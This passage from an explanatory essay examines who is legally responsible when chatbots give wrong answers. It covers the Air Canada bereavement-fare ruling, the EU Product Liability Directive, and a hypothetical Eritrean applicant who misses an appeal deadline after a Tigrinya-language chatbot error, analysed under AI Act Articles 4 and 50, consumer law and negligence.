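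Bertina and Shakeri report that several states have limited or prohibited AI therapy without professional oversight. Illinois did so in August 2025. These restrictions protect people from bad treatment, but they may also remove the only treatment some of them can afford.

Courts can also use ordinary law to hold companies responsible for what their chatbots say. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement fare after his journey. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. It rejected the airline's arguments that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and that Moffatt should have checked its answer against another page of the airline's website. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the airline's duty to Moffatt was unusually clear because he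 was a customer asking a company about its own prices.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. The directive does not treat information as a product, so courts may have to decide whether a false answer is a defect in the chatbot or just bad information.

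### A missed deadline

In a hypothetical case, an Eritrean woman in an EU country receives a letter refusing her a residence permit. She has no lawyer, and she asks a free general-purpose chatbot how long she has to appeal. She asks in Tigrinya, a language with little digital text. The chatbot answers 30 days, but the limit is 14, and she files too late.

A Tigrinya speaker who asks a chatbot for legal help and is given the wrong date has breached no duty under the AI Act, because someone using a chatbot for personal purposes is not a deployer. The company that runs the chatbot may not have breached one either. Article 4 concerns the AI literacy of its staff. Article 50 requires it to tell her that she is talking to an AI system, and the guidelines suggest that it should remind her when she asks for legal help. If the notice appears only in English, it might well fail the requirement to be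 clear and the company could be fined, but a notice in Tigrinya would not have corrected the date.

The Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems probably don't apply when someone asks a general chatbot a legal question. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives exam scoring, recruitment software and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. Whether a system is high-risk depends partly on its intended purpose, which depends partly on how the provider describes and advertises it, so one user's question doesn't change the chatbot's category. Most of the high-risk rules don't apply yet anyway, because the omnibus has postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

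Makers of the most powerful models also have to assess "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale effects, for instance on public health or fundamental rights. Persistent errors across a whole language might count, but one missed deadline would not.

Consumer law offers a little more, because the AI Act leaves it in force. A company that advertised its chatbot as a reliable legal adviser in Tigrinya could be guilty of a misleading commercial practice. If it made no such promise and warned that answers can be wrong, the case against it would be weak. The new product liability rules would not help with a lost permit, since she suffered no injury or damage to property. She might still sue for negligence under national law, but she would have to persuade a court that the company owed her a duty of care. She would probably need a lawyer for that, and she didn't have one, which is why she asked the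 chatbot.

The answer changes if the wrong date reached her another way.

| Source of the wrong date | Who has duties under Articles 4 and 50 | Does the wrong date itself breach them? |
|---|---|---|
| A general chatbot on her phone | The company must disclose that it is AI | No |
| A chatbot that the immigration office developed and runs under its own name | The office must disclose that it is AI and support its staff's AI literacy | No, but national law on official advice may apply |
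| A charity worker who asked a chatbot and passed on the answer | The charity must support its staff's AI literacy | No, but ordinary rules on negligent advice may apply |

The charity would not have to tell her that AI was involved, because she dealt with a person. She might trust the answer more for that reason. But she would know whom to complain to, as she would with the immigration office. She has the least protection in the first case, where she was on her own.

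A rule aimed at her problem would require providers to test their chatbots in the languages they answer in and to tell users, in those languages, where the chatbots are unreliable. It could also require providers to refer people with urgent legal questions to a human adviser, though the referral would be useful only if an adviser who spoke Tigrinya were available. Companies might respond by dropping smaller languages, so a regulator would have to watch for that.
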